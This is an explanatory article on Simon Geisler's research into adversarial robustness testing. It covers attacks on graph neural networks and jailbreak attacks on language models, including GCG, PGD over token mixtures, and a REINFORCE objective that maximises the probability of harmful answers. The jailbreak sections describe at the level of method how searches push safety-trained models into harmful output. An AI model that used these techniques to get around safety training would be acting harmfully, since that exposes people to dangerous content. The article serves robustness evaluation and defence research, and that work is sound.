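# Simon Geisler on testing the safety of language models with strong adaptive attacks

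## Who is Simon Geisler, and what is a robustness test?

Simon Geisler is a machine learning researcher who studies how to test the robustness of neural networks, which is their ability to keep behaving as intended when someone has chosen an input to make them fail. He trained at the Technical University of Munich (TUM), where he worked on attacks against graph neural networks, which make predictions about items in a network. He later turned to large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots. A robustness test runs an adversarial attack, which is a search for an input that makes the model fail, and counts how often the search succeeds.

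Geisler and his co-authors defend three positions on how to run such tests on language models. First, an attack should aim at any harmful answer the model might give, because aiming at one pre-written answer gives a misleading measure of the model's safety. Second, attacks should take little compute, so that researchers can test at scale and train models against them. Third, there is little evidence that a defence works until it survives an adaptive attack, meaning one designed for the particular model and defence under test.

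### Career and authorship

Before moving into research, Geisler worked from 2015 to 2020 as a data scientist in the automated-driving business of Bosch, the German engineering company, according to his page at TUM. He also took a master's degree in data science during those years. His first paper with Stephan Günnemann's group at TUM, on making graph neural networks more reliable, appeared in 2020. The Munich Center for Machine Learning's *Research Group Stephan Günnemann* describes Günnemann's main aim as making machine learning reliable enough for safe use, with a particular interest in graphs. Geisler was a research intern at Google DeepMind in London from June to October 2022, and TUM now lists him among the group's alumni.

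ML Anthology's page *Geisler, Simon* lists 24 publications from 2020 to 2025, counting workshop versions. Judging by their titles, most of those before 2024 concern graphs and none concerns large language models. *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2024) presented a faster way to attack a language model, and *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) presented a different goal for the attack. Geisler also continued to publish about graphs in both years.

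Geisler shares credit for the three positions with his co-authors. Günnemann is a co-author of all 24 publications, and Geisler is listed first on eight. The arguments about fixed targets and about attacks on language models that need little compute are the safest to attribute to him, since he is first author of both papers that make them. The demand for adaptive attacks is more widely shared. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) made the case on graphs, and its two first-named authors contributed equally. (His university page lists him first, though the published paper lists him second.) He also shares the leading role with Lukas Gosch and Daniel Sturm on *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* (Gosch, Geisler and colleagues), a study of training a model on attacks against itself so that it learns to resist them.

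Geisler is second author, after Leo Schwinn, of a 2024 re-examination of circuit breakers, a defence that trains a language model to disrupt its internal representations when it starts a harmful answer. He is also third of six authors of the critique *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025). Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues had already warned about overrated defences for language models in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2023), which Günnemann co-wrote but Geisler did not. So "Geisler's view" is partly shorthand for the view of a group of researchers in Munich, and he is one of its leading authors.

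### How a language model comes to an answer

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The system picks one, adds it to the text, and the model computes a fresh set of probabilities for the token after that. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product with one factor per token:

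$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

If a model gives the first token of a three-token answer a probability of 0.5, the second 0.8 given the first, and the third 0.9 given the first two, the whole answer has probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36. The remaining 0.64 is spread over other answers. A model therefore has a distribution over answers to a question rather than a single answer, and the user usually sees a random draw from it. Testers often prefer greedy generation, which takes the most likely next token at every step, because it gives the same text each time.

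Safety training shifts probability within this distribution so that nearly all of it falls on refusals after a dangerous request. Harmful answers remain possible, but with very small probabilities. A jailbreak is an adversarial attack that gets a safety-trained model to give an answer it should refuse, usually by adding text to the request without changing the model itself. The added text is part of $x$, so it appears in every factor of the product, and a well-chosen addition can move probability from refusals to a harmful answer.

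Researchers report the result as an attack success rate, the share of test requests on which the attack succeeds. There may be thousands of answers to read, so they normally determine success with a judge, a second language model that classifies each of the first model's answers as harmful or not.

Geisler's attacks on language models are white-box attacks, which means they can use the model's parameters and gradients. A gradient shows how a small change in each part of the input would change the attacker's score, which helps the attacker find promising changes. Few real attackers have this access to a company's best model. Geisler's reason for allowing it goes back to his work on graphs. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) describes white-box attacks as assuming the most powerful adversary. They therefore show a defender how a model holds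 up in the worst case.

### Graphs, links and budgets

A graph in this sense is a set of items with links between them, such as research papers linked by citations or bank accounts linked by payments. A graph neural network makes predictions about items from their features and links. For example, it might guess a paper's field from its words and citations. The survey chapter *Graph Neural Networks* lists fraud detection and the prediction of molecular properties among the uses of these networks.

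Each prediction depends partly on an item's neighbours, so an attacker may be able to change the prediction without altering the item itself. For example, a fraudster might change what the network infers about a suspicious account by making a few extra payments from it to respectable accounts.

If the attacker could rewire the whole graph, a wrong prediction would mean little, because hardly anything of the original would remain. So researchers set a budget. They write the links as a table $A$ of zeros and ones, with a one wherever two items have a link, and let the attacker choose any altered table $\tilde{A}$ that satisfies

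$$\lVert \tilde{A} - A \rVert_0 \le 2\Delta$$

The left side counts the entries that differ. $\Delta$ is the number of links the attacker may add or remove, and the 2 is there because each link appears twice in the table, once for each of its ends. When the attack targets every test item at once in a trained network, Mujkanovic and colleagues set the budget at 5% of all links, which allows 400 changes on a graph with 8,000 links. When the attack targets a single item, the budget equals the number of links the item already has.

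Even a small budget allows too many options to try one by one. PubMed, a graph of 19,717 items that researchers used to regard as large, has about 194 million pairs of items that could have a link. An attacker who can make two changes has about 19 quadrillion combinations to choose from. For text, a vocabulary of 65,000 tokens gives roughly $10^{96}$ ways to write a twenty-token addition to a prompt. Jailbreak research doesn't strictly need to limit how much the attacker changes the prompt, because the judge assesses only whether the answer is harmful. In practice, the attacker may usually append any text up to a certain length. In both settings, an attack can search only some of the options, so it can miss ones that would work.

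### What a failed attack tells you

Call $R$ the share of test requests on which the model holds firm against every input the rules permit. This is the number a tester would like to know. If an attack has success rate $s$, it has found a working input for that share of the requests, so the model cannot be robust on those, and

$$R \le 1 - s$$

A failed attack is inconclusive, because the model may be robust or the search may have missed an input that works. Mujkanovic and colleagues state the general rule that attacks give an upper bound on robustness.

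Suppose a company tests its model on 100 dangerous requests. A weak attack succeeds on 5 of them, and the company announces that the model resists 95% of attacks. A month later, someone runs a stronger attack on the same model with the same requests and succeeds on 60. The model's robustness was therefore already at most 40% when the company announced 95%, and the higher figure was mostly due to the weakness of the attack. Combining the results of both attacks can lower the limit further. If the weak attack's 5 successes were all on requests where the strong attack failed, then 65 requests have a known failure and the limit is 35%.

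A lower limit requires certificates, which are mathematical proofs that no permitted change to the input can alter the model's prediction. If certificates covered 10 of the 100 cases, the true figure would lie between 10% and 40%, and better attacks and better proofs would narrow that range. Geisler has co-authored work on certificates for graph neural networks. His attack papers on language models provide only the upper limit, so at best they can show that a good attack has not yet broken a model.

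Each of the three positions addresses a different reason that limit can stay too high. An attack may optimise for a goal that doesn't match what the tester cares about, which is why the attack in the 2025 paper maximises the probability of a harmful answer in any wording. It may run out of computing time before it finds anything, which is why speed matters in the 2024 paper. Or it may not take the defence into account, and keep trying exactly the inputs that the defence filters out. In the plain-language summary of *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Geisler and his co-authors write that over-simple attacks make people wrongly believe that language models are safer than they are.

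The inequality gives a reliable limit only if the counted successes are real. If the judge had mistaken 10 harmless answers for harmful ones, the strong attack would really have succeeded 50 times, and the limit would rise from 40% to 50%. With only 100 requests, luck could explain a gap between 5 successes and 8, but hardly one between 5 and 60. Beyer and colleagues argue that small datasets, inconsistent methods and unreliable evaluation set-ups can sometimes make it impossible to compare attacks and defences fairly, and their criticism applies to strong attacks as much as to weak ones.

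The limit also depends on how much the attacker knows. A company that keeps its model's parameters secret could fairly object that a white-box figure exaggerates the present danger. Mujkanovic and colleagues partly agree, saying that weaker attacks remain relevant to security because a real adversary is unlikely to know everything about a model. The objection is much weaker for a model whose parameters anyone can download.

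### The lesson from image classifiers

Geisler took his standard from older research on image classifiers. In 2014 Christian Szegedy and colleagues described how easily small, calculated changes to a picture could make a classifier give the wrong label. Researchers proposed many defences, but until about 2017 they tested most of them against fairly weak attacks that were not adapted to the defence.

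Mujkanovic and colleagues call what came next a "bitter lesson". In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner showed that an attacker could easily get around ten methods for detecting adversarial inputs. A year later Anish Athalye and colleagues broke seven of the nine defences they examined. Those seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which means they included a step that makes the attacker's gradient useless, such as an operation no gradient can pass through. An attack that follows the gradient then fails, and the test result looks excellent. But the inputs that fool the classifier still exist, and an attacker can find them by replacing that step with a smooth approximation.

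In 2020, Florian Tramèr and colleagues found that adaptive attacks are hard to design well and concluded that a good one needs a consistent objective, meaning that a better score always indicates a stronger attack. Without one, an attack can keep improving its score while getting no closer to making the model fail. Geisler and his co-authors cite this requirement in their papers on graphs and on language models, and in the graph study they complain that their own field had completely ignored the lesson.

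When Geisler changed subject, it was an open question whether the lesson carried over to language models. Schwinn and colleagues expected that it would, and showed on one recent defence how easily a tester can overestimate robustness. Carlini drew the same comparison in remarks that Willison (2024) reproduced. He said that researchers had great trouble finding defences that worked even for labelling images correctly, which is a very simple objective, and that "Don't give harmful answers" is a much vaguer one.

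AutoAttack, a standardised attack that anyone can run, eventually gave image researchers a common test for new defences. Jailbreak testing has no equivalent yet, according to the 2026 paper *Black-Box, Adaptive, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful, Applicable... Attacks Are All You Need*. Anyone testing a language model's defence still has to make choices that AutoAttack has largely settled for images, starting with what the attack should try to make the model write.

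## Why does a fixed target answer misjudge a model's safety?

Most automated jailbreaks optimize a proxy for harm. The attacker writes the opening of a compliant answer in advance, then searches for an addition to the prompt that makes this opening as likely as possible. The papers call this fixed-target objective the affirmative response objective. Geisler and his co-authors argue that an attack can score very well on it without getting the model to do anything harmful, so a tester who sees such an attack fail learns little about the model. Geisler had encountered the same kind of problem on graphs four years earlier.

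### The precedent on graphs

An attacker who wants to lower a graph neural network's accuracy can't optimise accuracy directly. Each prediction is either right or wrong, and a slight change in the links usually doesn't alter it, so there is no gradient to follow. Attackers therefore maximise a smoother substitute, which was usually the average cross-entropy over all items. For one item, cross-entropy is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives to the item's correct label.

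In *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (2021), Geisler and colleagues found that cross-entropy is a poor substitute for accuracy when an attack on many items has to share one small budget. On large graphs, they often saw cross-entropy rise while accuracy stayed the same. The cause is the logarithm in cross-entropy. Suppose there are two possible labels and the network gives an item's correct label a probability of 0.10, so it already gets that item wrong. Lowering that probability to 0.01 raises the item's cross-entropy by 2.3. Lowering another item's probability from 0.55 to 0.45 turns a right prediction into a wrong one but raises cross-entropy by only 0.2. An attacker who maximizes cross-entropy will therefore use links on the item that is already wrong, which cannot reduce accuracy any further.

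According to the paper, a better substitute should give no credit for changing items the network already gets wrong, and it should favour items whose predictions are close to flipping. The paper proves that a greedy attack using such a score lowers accuracy as much as possible, provided that the attacked items don't influence one another and that less certain predictions take fewer changes to flip. Masked cross-entropy is one such score, and it averages only over items the network still gets right. On the PubMed graph, a greedy attack using it lowered accuracy twice as much as the same attack using ordinary cross-entropy.

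Masked cross-entropy hardly helped Projected Gradient Descent (PGD), an attack that takes gradient steps and returns to the permitted inputs after each one. The authors' likely explanation is that an item stopped counting toward the score as soon as the model misclassified it, so PGD undid its changes and the model classified the item correctly again. For PGD they used another score, which keeps rewarding changes until the item is well past the point of misclassification. The right objective for an attack therefore depends partly on its search method.

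Average cross-entropy therefore lacks the consistency that Tramèr and colleagues require of an objective. One altered input can score higher than another yet do less of the damage the tester cares about, so even a perfect search can end in a failed attack.

### What a fixed target leaves out

In the REINFORCE paper of February 2025, Geisler and colleagues bring the same charge against jailbreaks. Write $y^*$ for the pre-written opening and $\tilde{x}$ for the altered prompt. The fixed-target objective is then

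$$\max_{\tilde{x}} \; P(y^* \mid \tilde{x})$$

This formula doesn't depend on what the answer means, so the model can produce the opening and still refuse, change the subject or make a joke of the request. The formula also leaves out the rest of the model's distribution over answers, so a harmful answer that begins any other way isn't counted. Attackers also typically use the same opening for every model, including models that rarely begin an answer that way.

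The paper's example is Gemma 1.1 7B, a small open model from Google. The authors attacked it with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a 2023 attack that uses gradients to guide its search over token replacements. GCG found text to add to the prompt that made the target opening more than 60% likely, which is close to ideal by the fixed-target score. The model then completed the answer harmlessly, "almost mocking the attacker". The attack succeeded when the authors kept GCG as the search method but changed the objective.

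Other studies found the same problem. In *AdvPrefix*, a study from Meta, Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024) collected 800 answers from fixed-target GCG attacks on four models and labelled them by hand. As the target opening became more likely, the models refused outright less often, but more of their answers were incomplete or didn't really do what the request asked, and more than 80% of the attacks still failed. The researchers then skipped the search, wrote the opening into the model's answer themselves and let the model continue. Direct refusals disappeared, but the success rate was not much higher. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) also reports that getting the opening doesn't guarantee a harmful answer of any quality.

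Fixed openings also distort comparisons between models, according to *Position: LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2026), the conference version of the critique that Geisler co-wrote. If a model's natural way of agreeing differs from the template, the attack becomes harder and the model looks more robust than it is. Even mishandling a white-space token at the start of the target cut GCG's success rate on Llama 2 7B by 28%.

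These openings are also so popular that developers can train against them. The position paper's example is R2D2, a model that its makers trained on GCG attacks. R2D2 resists other attacks fairly well when they use the standard target strings, but it remains vulnerable to PAIR, which uses a second language model to rewrite the prompt and relies much less on the target string. A test with the standard openings would miss that weakness.

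### Counting every harmful answer

Geisler and his co-authors replace the fixed target with the probability that the model's answer is harmful, whatever its wording:

$$P(\text{harmful} \mid \tilde{x}) = \sum_{y} P(y \mid \tilde{x}) \, P(\text{harmful} \mid y)$$

The expected-harm objective, called the REINFORCE objective in the paper, is a sum over all possible answers. Each answer $y$ contributes its probability multiplied by the probability that it is harmful, which the attack takes from a judge.

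A made-up example shows how far the two objectives can disagree. Prompt A makes the target opening 60% likely. Only 5% of the answers that begin this way are harmful, and all the model's other answers are refusals. Prompt B makes the target opening only 10% likely, but half of the answers that begin with it are harmful, and so are 30% of all other answers. The probabilities of harm are

$$\text{A: } 0.6 \times 0.05 = 0.03 \qquad \text{B: } 0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.3 = 0.32$$

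The fixed-target objective ranks A far above B (60% to 10%), even though B is more than ten times as likely to produce harm. An attacker who keeps A may report that the model resisted the attack, when a much more harmful prompt was available.

A fixed target can also make a model look less safe than it is. A judge that gives too much weight to a compliant opening may count some of A's empty answers as successes. Zhu and colleagues found that existing judges counted incomplete and off-target answers as successes. On Gemma 2, about 10% of attacks really succeeded, but judges counted up to nearly 40% as successful.

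### How a few answers can guide the search

The sum in the formula runs over more answers than anyone could list, so the attack has to estimate it. The paper uses REINFORCE, a method from reinforcement learning (training by reward) that Ronald Williams published in 1992. Let $h(y)$ be the judge's score for answer $y$, between 0 and 1. Because the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm,

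$$\nabla P(\text{harmful} \mid \tilde{x}) = \sum_{y} P(y \mid \tilde{x}) \, h(y) \, \nabla \log P(y \mid \tilde{x})$$

The right-hand side is an average over the answers the model itself would give, so the attacker can draw a few answers, have the judge score them, and average the results. The attack needs only a numerical score for each answer, not the judge's gradient.

A handful of answers gives a noisy estimate. To reduce the noise, the attack weights each answer by its score minus the average score of the others. If three answers score 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, the first gets a weight of 0.9 − 0.15 = 0.75, and the other two get −0.3 and −0.45. The attack then changes the prompt to make the harmful answer more likely and the two mostly harmless ones less likely. If all the answers are equally harmless, the weights are all zero and give no direction, so the attack adds a small constant that pushes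 the search away from all of them.

The fixed-target objective is a special case of this procedure. If the sampler always returns the pre-written opening $y^*$ and the judge always gives it a score of 1, the estimate reduces to $\nabla \log P(y^* \mid \tilde{x})$, the gradient that a fixed-target attack follows. This is a biased estimate of the gradient of expected harm, because the sample does not depend on what the model would produce.

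The working attack also uses a biased sample, though a less extreme one. A safety-trained model almost never gives a harmful answer at the start of the search, so random answers alone would provide little to learn from. The attack therefore combines up to four answers: the pre-written opening, one random answer, the greedy answer, and the most likely harmful answer found so far. In tests on Llama 3 8B, the opening and the random answer together did no better than ordinary GCG. Adding the harmful answer raised the success rate to 56%, and adding the greedy answer raised it to 73%.

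One attack, traced step by step, shows why the memory helps. At step 7 a random answer was harmful, and the attack began to favour it. By step 17 the greedy answer was harmful too. The target opening became somewhat more likely during the first steps, then less likely again. A fixed-target attack would have scored that drop as a step backwards, although the search had found a different way to a harmful answer.

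### Results on five models

Geisler and colleagues tested both objectives on 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark with its own judges. They kept the other main settings of GCG and PGD unchanged. The attack success rates were as follows.

| Model | GCG, fixed target | GCG, expected harm | PGD, fixed target | PGD, expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57% | 88% | 56% | 82% |
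| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% | 87% | 54% | 84% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32% | 56% | 17% | 22% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 73% | 57% | 69% |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86% | 95% | 87% | 94% |

With GCG, switching to the new objective lowers the upper limit on Llama 3 8B's robustness from 65% to 27%, even though the model is unchanged. This gap is too large to be due to chance on 200 requests. The difference for PGD on Llama 2 7B could be due to chance, since the new objective succeeded on about 44 requests and the old one on about 34. Vicuna showed little robustness under either objective.

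The new objective takes more computation because the attack has to generate and judge answers as it runs. With it, an average GCG step took 9.4 times as long. Geisler and his coauthors therefore also compared attacks by running time on 50 requests, letting ordinary GCG run for ten times its usual number of steps. On Llama 3 8B, the new objective was still ahead at most running times, so the extra computation doesn't explain the gain.

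GCG uses its objective twice in each step. The objective's gradient suggests many possible token replacements, and the attack then uses the objective to score the resulting prompts and keeps the best one. Another experiment varied these two uses separately on Llama 3 8B to locate the gain more precisely. Choosing among completely random replacements with the new objective beat ordinary GCG by a large margin. Choosing with the new objective also worked well when the fixed-target gradient suggested the replacements.

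A crude search with a better goal beat a refined search with a worse one, which is good evidence for the paper's main argument. The result also makes the REINFORCE gradient look less important than the paper's title suggests. Most of the benefit seems to come from recognising a good prompt when the search happens to produce one. The authors suspect this is because GCG tries so many candidates at each step that some will be good anyway.

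### Would a better fixed target do as well?

Zhu and colleagues had considered almost the same ideal, an "oracle objective" defined as the total probability of all harmful answers. They rejected it as impractical because estimating it would mean sampling many long answers. Instead, they kept the fixed opening and chose it more carefully for each model and request. Their method looks for openings that the model can easily be led to produce and that it tends to follow with a complete, relevant answer. An attack can also target several such openings at once.

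This change raised GCG's success rate on Llama 3 8B from 14% to 80% when the attack could write the whole prompt, and from 16% to 70% when it could only add text to the request. Other gains were often smaller. On Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the rate rose from 47% to 59% when the attack could write the whole prompt.

Geisler and colleagues compared the two methods on Llama 3 8B. GCG with an AdvPrefix opening as its fixed target succeeded on 70% of requests, against 73% for the expected-harm objective with the standard opening, a difference too small to separate the methods. On this model, the standard target lowered the success rate mostly because it fit the model poorly, and a well-chosen opening recovered nearly all of the loss. Using the AdvPrefix opening as one of the sampled answers in the expected-harm attack gave 81%, so the two ideas can work together. The gap between the methods was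 much wider when the model had an added defence such as circuit breakers, which makes the case for an objective that adapts during the attack stronger for such models.

### How consistent is the new objective?

In theory, the expected-harm objective is consistent because its score is the quantity the tester wants to know. This requires enough sampled answers and a well-calibrated judge, meaning that 80% of the answers it scores at 0.8 are harmful. The authors therefore call the objective "asymptotically" consistent. In an appendix, they say that the version they run is not strictly consistent, because it uses so few answers, chooses them with a bias, and measures each against an average that changes from step to step. They report that the score still tracks the attack's progress well. The judge is also far from ideal. It scores nearly every answer close to 0 or 1, which gives the search little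 information about whether it is getting closer to a harmful answer.

In the GCG experiments, the judge that guided the attack also decided whether it had succeeded. An attack could exploit this by finding answers that the judge wrongly counts as successes. The PGD experiments offer a partial check because they used one HarmBench judge for guidance and another for scoring. On Gemma 1.1 2B, the guiding judge counted 96% of the attacks as successes, but the second judge counted only 70% when scoring answers of the same length. With longer answers it counted 82%, still well above the 56% for the fixed target. So some of the apparent success was specific to the guiding judge, but most of the improvement over the fixed target remained. The two judges may share some mistakes because they come from the same benchmark.

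*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), whose corresponding author is Geisler's former colleague Leo Schwinn, names the REINFORCE attack as a risk for "explicit judge hacking". The study compared judges' verdicts with human labels. On answers from Llama 3.1 8B, one judge separated harmful from harmless with a score of 0.64 for ordinary GCG and 0.48 for the REINFORCE version, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This is a serious warning about the reported success rates, but it doesn't show that the improvement over GCG was false. People labelled only answers that another judge had already called harmful, which leaves out refusals that are easy to classify.

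The objective also differs from the final score, because it covers the whole distribution of answers while the reported success rates depend only on the greedy answer. Prompt B in the example above produces a harmful answer 32% of the time, yet it would count as a failed attack if its greedy answer were a refusal. A user who tried it five times would have an 85% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. Geisler and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and their attack gives the greedy answer extra weight when choosing its best prompt. Beyer and colleagues later called greedy generation unrealistic in their position paper.

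Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) followed up on this point in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, drawing many answers during each attack and scoring them with a different judge. They found that GCG works mainly by suppressing refusals, and that the remaining answers become no more harmful as the attack goes on. They had expected the fixed target to be the cause, since it rewards compliance without measuring harm. But the REINFORCE version showed very similar curves, and they could not explain why. If the finding holds more widely, the new objective is better at getting models to comply than at steering them towards more harmful answers, and so achieves less than its formula would lead one to expect.

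The same study proposes an objective that needs neither a target nor a judge. It spreads the model's probability over many possible first tokens, so that repeated sampling produces varied answers. After a full attack on Llama 3.1 8B, at least one of 50 sampled answers was harmful for 84% of requests, against 79% with the fixed target. With a single greedy answer, the fixed target did better, at 37% against 29%. The best objective therefore depends on how many attempts the tester allows the attacker, though a fixed target is still a reasonable choice when sampling many times.

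Some work on defences also measures the probability of harm. *DoubtProbe* (2026) defines the attacker's aim as maximising the chance that a prompt gets past the defence and that a judge finds the resulting answer harmful, allowing for randomness in the model's output. Agreement on this aim doesn't settle how to pursue it. In a position paper, Geisler, Beyer and colleagues say that fully consistent objectives may not be feasible for generative models, but they still ask researchers to look for more direct ways to optimise for success. Later evidence supports these expectations, which are more modest than those in the REINFORCE paper.

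### Targets for more capable models

In the REINFORCE paper, Geisler and colleagues also make a longer-term argument, which depends less on today's success rates. They argue that as models become more capable, people will be unable to keep writing the target failures by hand. A tester can guess how a bad answer to a familiar dangerous request would begin, but there may be no obvious opening to write down for a mistake in work the tester barely understands. Their formula also works with scores other than harm, such as whether an answer is factually wrong. Recognising a failure is easier than predicting its wording, but a judge would still have to do it, and Geisler and colleagues are counting on judges to improve.

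## What do cheaper attacks make possible?

Counting every harmful answer made each GCG step about nine times slower. Geisler's first paper on language models had been about how much computation attacks need. In February 2024, Geisler and colleagues pointed out that attacks searching over tokens typically call the model more than 100,000 times. They argued that this makes the attacks unsuitable for quantitative studies and adversarial training.

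Adversarial training needs many attacks because the model changes as it learns. A prompt that broke it an hour ago may no longer work, so the trainer has to keep finding new ones. If a training run needs 50,000 attacks, generating them on a single processor takes about 35 days at one minute each and almost a year at ten minutes each.

### Graphs with millions of items

Geisler had already dealt with a similar obstacle in attacks on graphs, where the main limit was memory. A gradient attack on a graph adjusts a number for every possible link, and a graph with $n$ items has about $n^2$ possible links, so ten times as many items need a hundred times the memory. Attacking even PubMed, a graph with fewer than 20,000 items, took about 20 GB.

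The attack Geisler and colleagues published in 2021 considers one random block of possible links at a time. It gives each link in the block a probability of being changed, adjusts these probabilities by following the gradient, and reduces them until the expected number of changes fits the budget. It keeps the links that look useful and replaces the rest with new random ones. Its memory use depends on the size of the block instead of $n^2$. On a large graph, most possible links never enter a block, so the attack can miss good ones, but on small graphs it did about as well as the version that considers every link.

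With this method, the team attacked all items at once on a graph of about 2.5 million items, and single items on a graph of 111 million. The attack on single items fit in 11 GB of memory. The team estimates that older methods would have needed about an exabyte, roughly 100 million times as much.

These tests also showed that attacks on single items needed much smaller budgets on the large graphs than on the small ones. On the graph of 2.5 million items, changing roughly 2% of the links pushed accuracy below 60%, no better than that of a network that ignores the links. These results are the best example in Geisler's work of an attack that needs fewer computing resources leading to a new finding about robustness.

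### Adversarial training on graphs

The 2021 paper left adversarial training for later because of the extra work during training. Gosch and colleagues took it up in 2023, using the random-block attack. Adversarial training looks for the network parameters $\theta$ that do best against the worst permitted graph:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \max_{\tilde{G} \in \mathcal{B}(G)} \; \sum_{i} \ell\big(f_\theta(\tilde{G})_i, \, y_i\big)$$

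Here $\mathcal{B}(G)$ is the set of graphs the attacker may produce from $G$, and $\ell$ measures the error on item $i$, whose correct label is $y_i$. Nobody can solve this exactly, so the trainer alternates between attacking the graph and training the network on the altered graph. Each new attack targets the updated network.

Earlier studies had reported some success with this, but Gosch and colleagues found a flaw in the tests. The training data included the unaltered test items, so the network could reach perfect robustness by memorising the original graph and ignoring the attacker's changes. The team proved this and trained a network that behaved almost exactly this way. Most of the gain in one well-known earlier study came from leaked information about the test items and had little to do with the attacks.

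They made three changes. They kept the test items out of training, used a more flexible network that learns how much weight to give to neighbours at each distance, and limited the number of changes the attacker could make around each item as well as in total. On the citation graph Cora-ML, a total budget of 5% allows 798 changes, while most items have fewer than three links, so without the limit around each item an attacker can replace an item's whole neighbourhood. In a small demonstration, a network trained against such an attacker learned to ignore the links almost entirely, which makes it robust but defeats the purpose of using a graph.

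On Citeseer, another citation graph, the flexible network with ordinary training classified 74.2% of items correctly without an attack and 50.8% under an adaptive attack with a budget of 25%. After adversarial training it scored 73.7% and 70.1%, so the training recovered most of the accuracy lost to the attack and barely reduced accuracy without one. The network was tested on the same attack it had trained against, which would normally be a reason for doubt, but certificates, which don't depend on any attack, improved too. For a randomised version of the network, the share of items that were classified correctly and whose prediction provably couldn't be changed by adding three links rose from 44% to 69%.

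Training on a graph of about 170,000 items took around 10 seconds per pass and less than 20 GB of memory, while the older method would have needed several terabytes. The more efficient attack led to working adversarial training on graphs two years later.

### How gradient steps work on text

PGD is the standard attack on image classifiers, because an attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter and see whether that helps. An attacker can't adjust tokens gradually like this, because there is nothing halfway between two tokens. GCG instead tries many replacement tokens at every step, which takes most of its compute.

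Geisler and colleagues let each position in the added text hold a weighted mixture of tokens during the search. With $L$ positions and a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens, the attack adjusts a table $X$ of weights that satisfy

$$X_{ij} \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{j=1}^{|V|} X_{ij} = 1 \quad \text{for every position } i$$

The model can process a mixture of tokens, and small changes to its mixing weights have small effects, so the attack can follow the gradient directly. But the attacker needs real text at the end, and a mixture may work very well while the nearest real tokens have no effect.

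Two projections address this after each gradient step. The first restores valid weights by subtracting the same amount from all of them and setting any negative ones to zero. If a step leaves three tokens with weights 0.7, 0.5 and 0.05, subtracting 0.1 gives 0.6, 0.4 and 0, which eliminates the third token. The second projection is meant to concentrate the remaining weight on fewer tokens. It uses the Gini index, $1 - \sum_j X_{ij}^2$, which is zero when a single token has all the weight. Changing the weights from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.8 and 0.2 lowers the index from 0.48 to 0.32. The attack then takes the heaviest token at each position, tests the resulting text on the model, and keeps the best text found so far.

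In one example, the projections cut the options at each position from about 65,000 tokens to about 10. Even so, the search sometimes took many steps to find better real text. According to the paper, most of the improvement over earlier gradient attacks came from the choice of mixtures. The second projection and a technique for varying the text's length gave small improvements, within the margin of error.

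### Was it really ten times faster?

The paper reports that PGD matches GCG's results up to ten times faster. On Vicuna 1.3 7B, an open model with weak safety training, PGD succeeded on 87% of requests at 60 seconds per prompt, GCG on 83%, and a gradient method from 2021 on 40%. This was an advance in 2024 because earlier gradient attacks of this kind had hardly worked on safety-trained models.

The comparison with GCG is less clear. The benchmark had 100 prompts, so a lead of four successes could easily be luck. The team had also tuned PGD on this model with half of the prompts. PGD attacked 25 prompts at once, which took about 25 minutes, and the team divided the total time by the number of prompts to get 60 seconds each. That average is a fair measure of how long a large study takes, but someone with a single prompt would not get an answer in a minute.

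The success rates come from matching text patterns in the answers. According to *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025), counting successes by looking for stock refusal phrases significantly overestimates them. The evidence for the tenfold speed-up comes from a different measure, the probability of the target answer over time on six models. Geisler rejected this fixed-target objective a year later. In the March 2025 revision, the team acknowledges that GCG was slightly better in some cases when a judge decided what counted as harmful. The fixed-target results in the later REINFORCE paper were mixed, with PGD well ahead on Llama 3 8B and well behind on Llama 2 7B.

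Beyer, Geisler and their colleagues add in their position paper that GCG looks slow partly because testers run it for more steps than it needs, and they call for comparisons at equal budgets. The Vicuna figures support this. GCG ran about 0.3 steps per second with 256 candidates per step, so it had tried roughly 4,600 prompts after 60 seconds. By then it had reached 83%, with less than a twentieth of the 100,000 calls that the paper gives as typical. Harder models need more calls, but testers could have made part of the saving by stopping GCG earlier.

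*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measures robustness by the computation needed to reach a 50% risk of a jailbreak, for each model and attack. Two versions of a model can have similar attack success rates even when one takes noticeably more computation to break. Between the 0.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, the computation needed for GCG rose by a factor of 20, from 24 to 482 trillion operations. For JailBroken, which relies on ready-made ways of rewording a request, it rose only from 8.5 to 23 trillion.

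The larger model has 14 times as many parameters, and the compute GCG needs grew by more than that. This supports Geisler's concern about attacks that need a lot of compute, since the problem gets worse as models grow. But PGD also has a stronger competitor than GCG in simple rewording, which needs no gradients. A tester who wants to attack a large model with little compute may do better with rewording.

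Attacks that take little compute also don't establish which model is safest. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) ran five families of attack on seven models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The models' ranking changed depending on how the study measured success, and it concludes that any ranking requires checking the judge's accuracy. Once attacks are fast enough to run by the thousand, the judge's reliability is the main limit on what testers can learn.

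### Did adversarial training follow?

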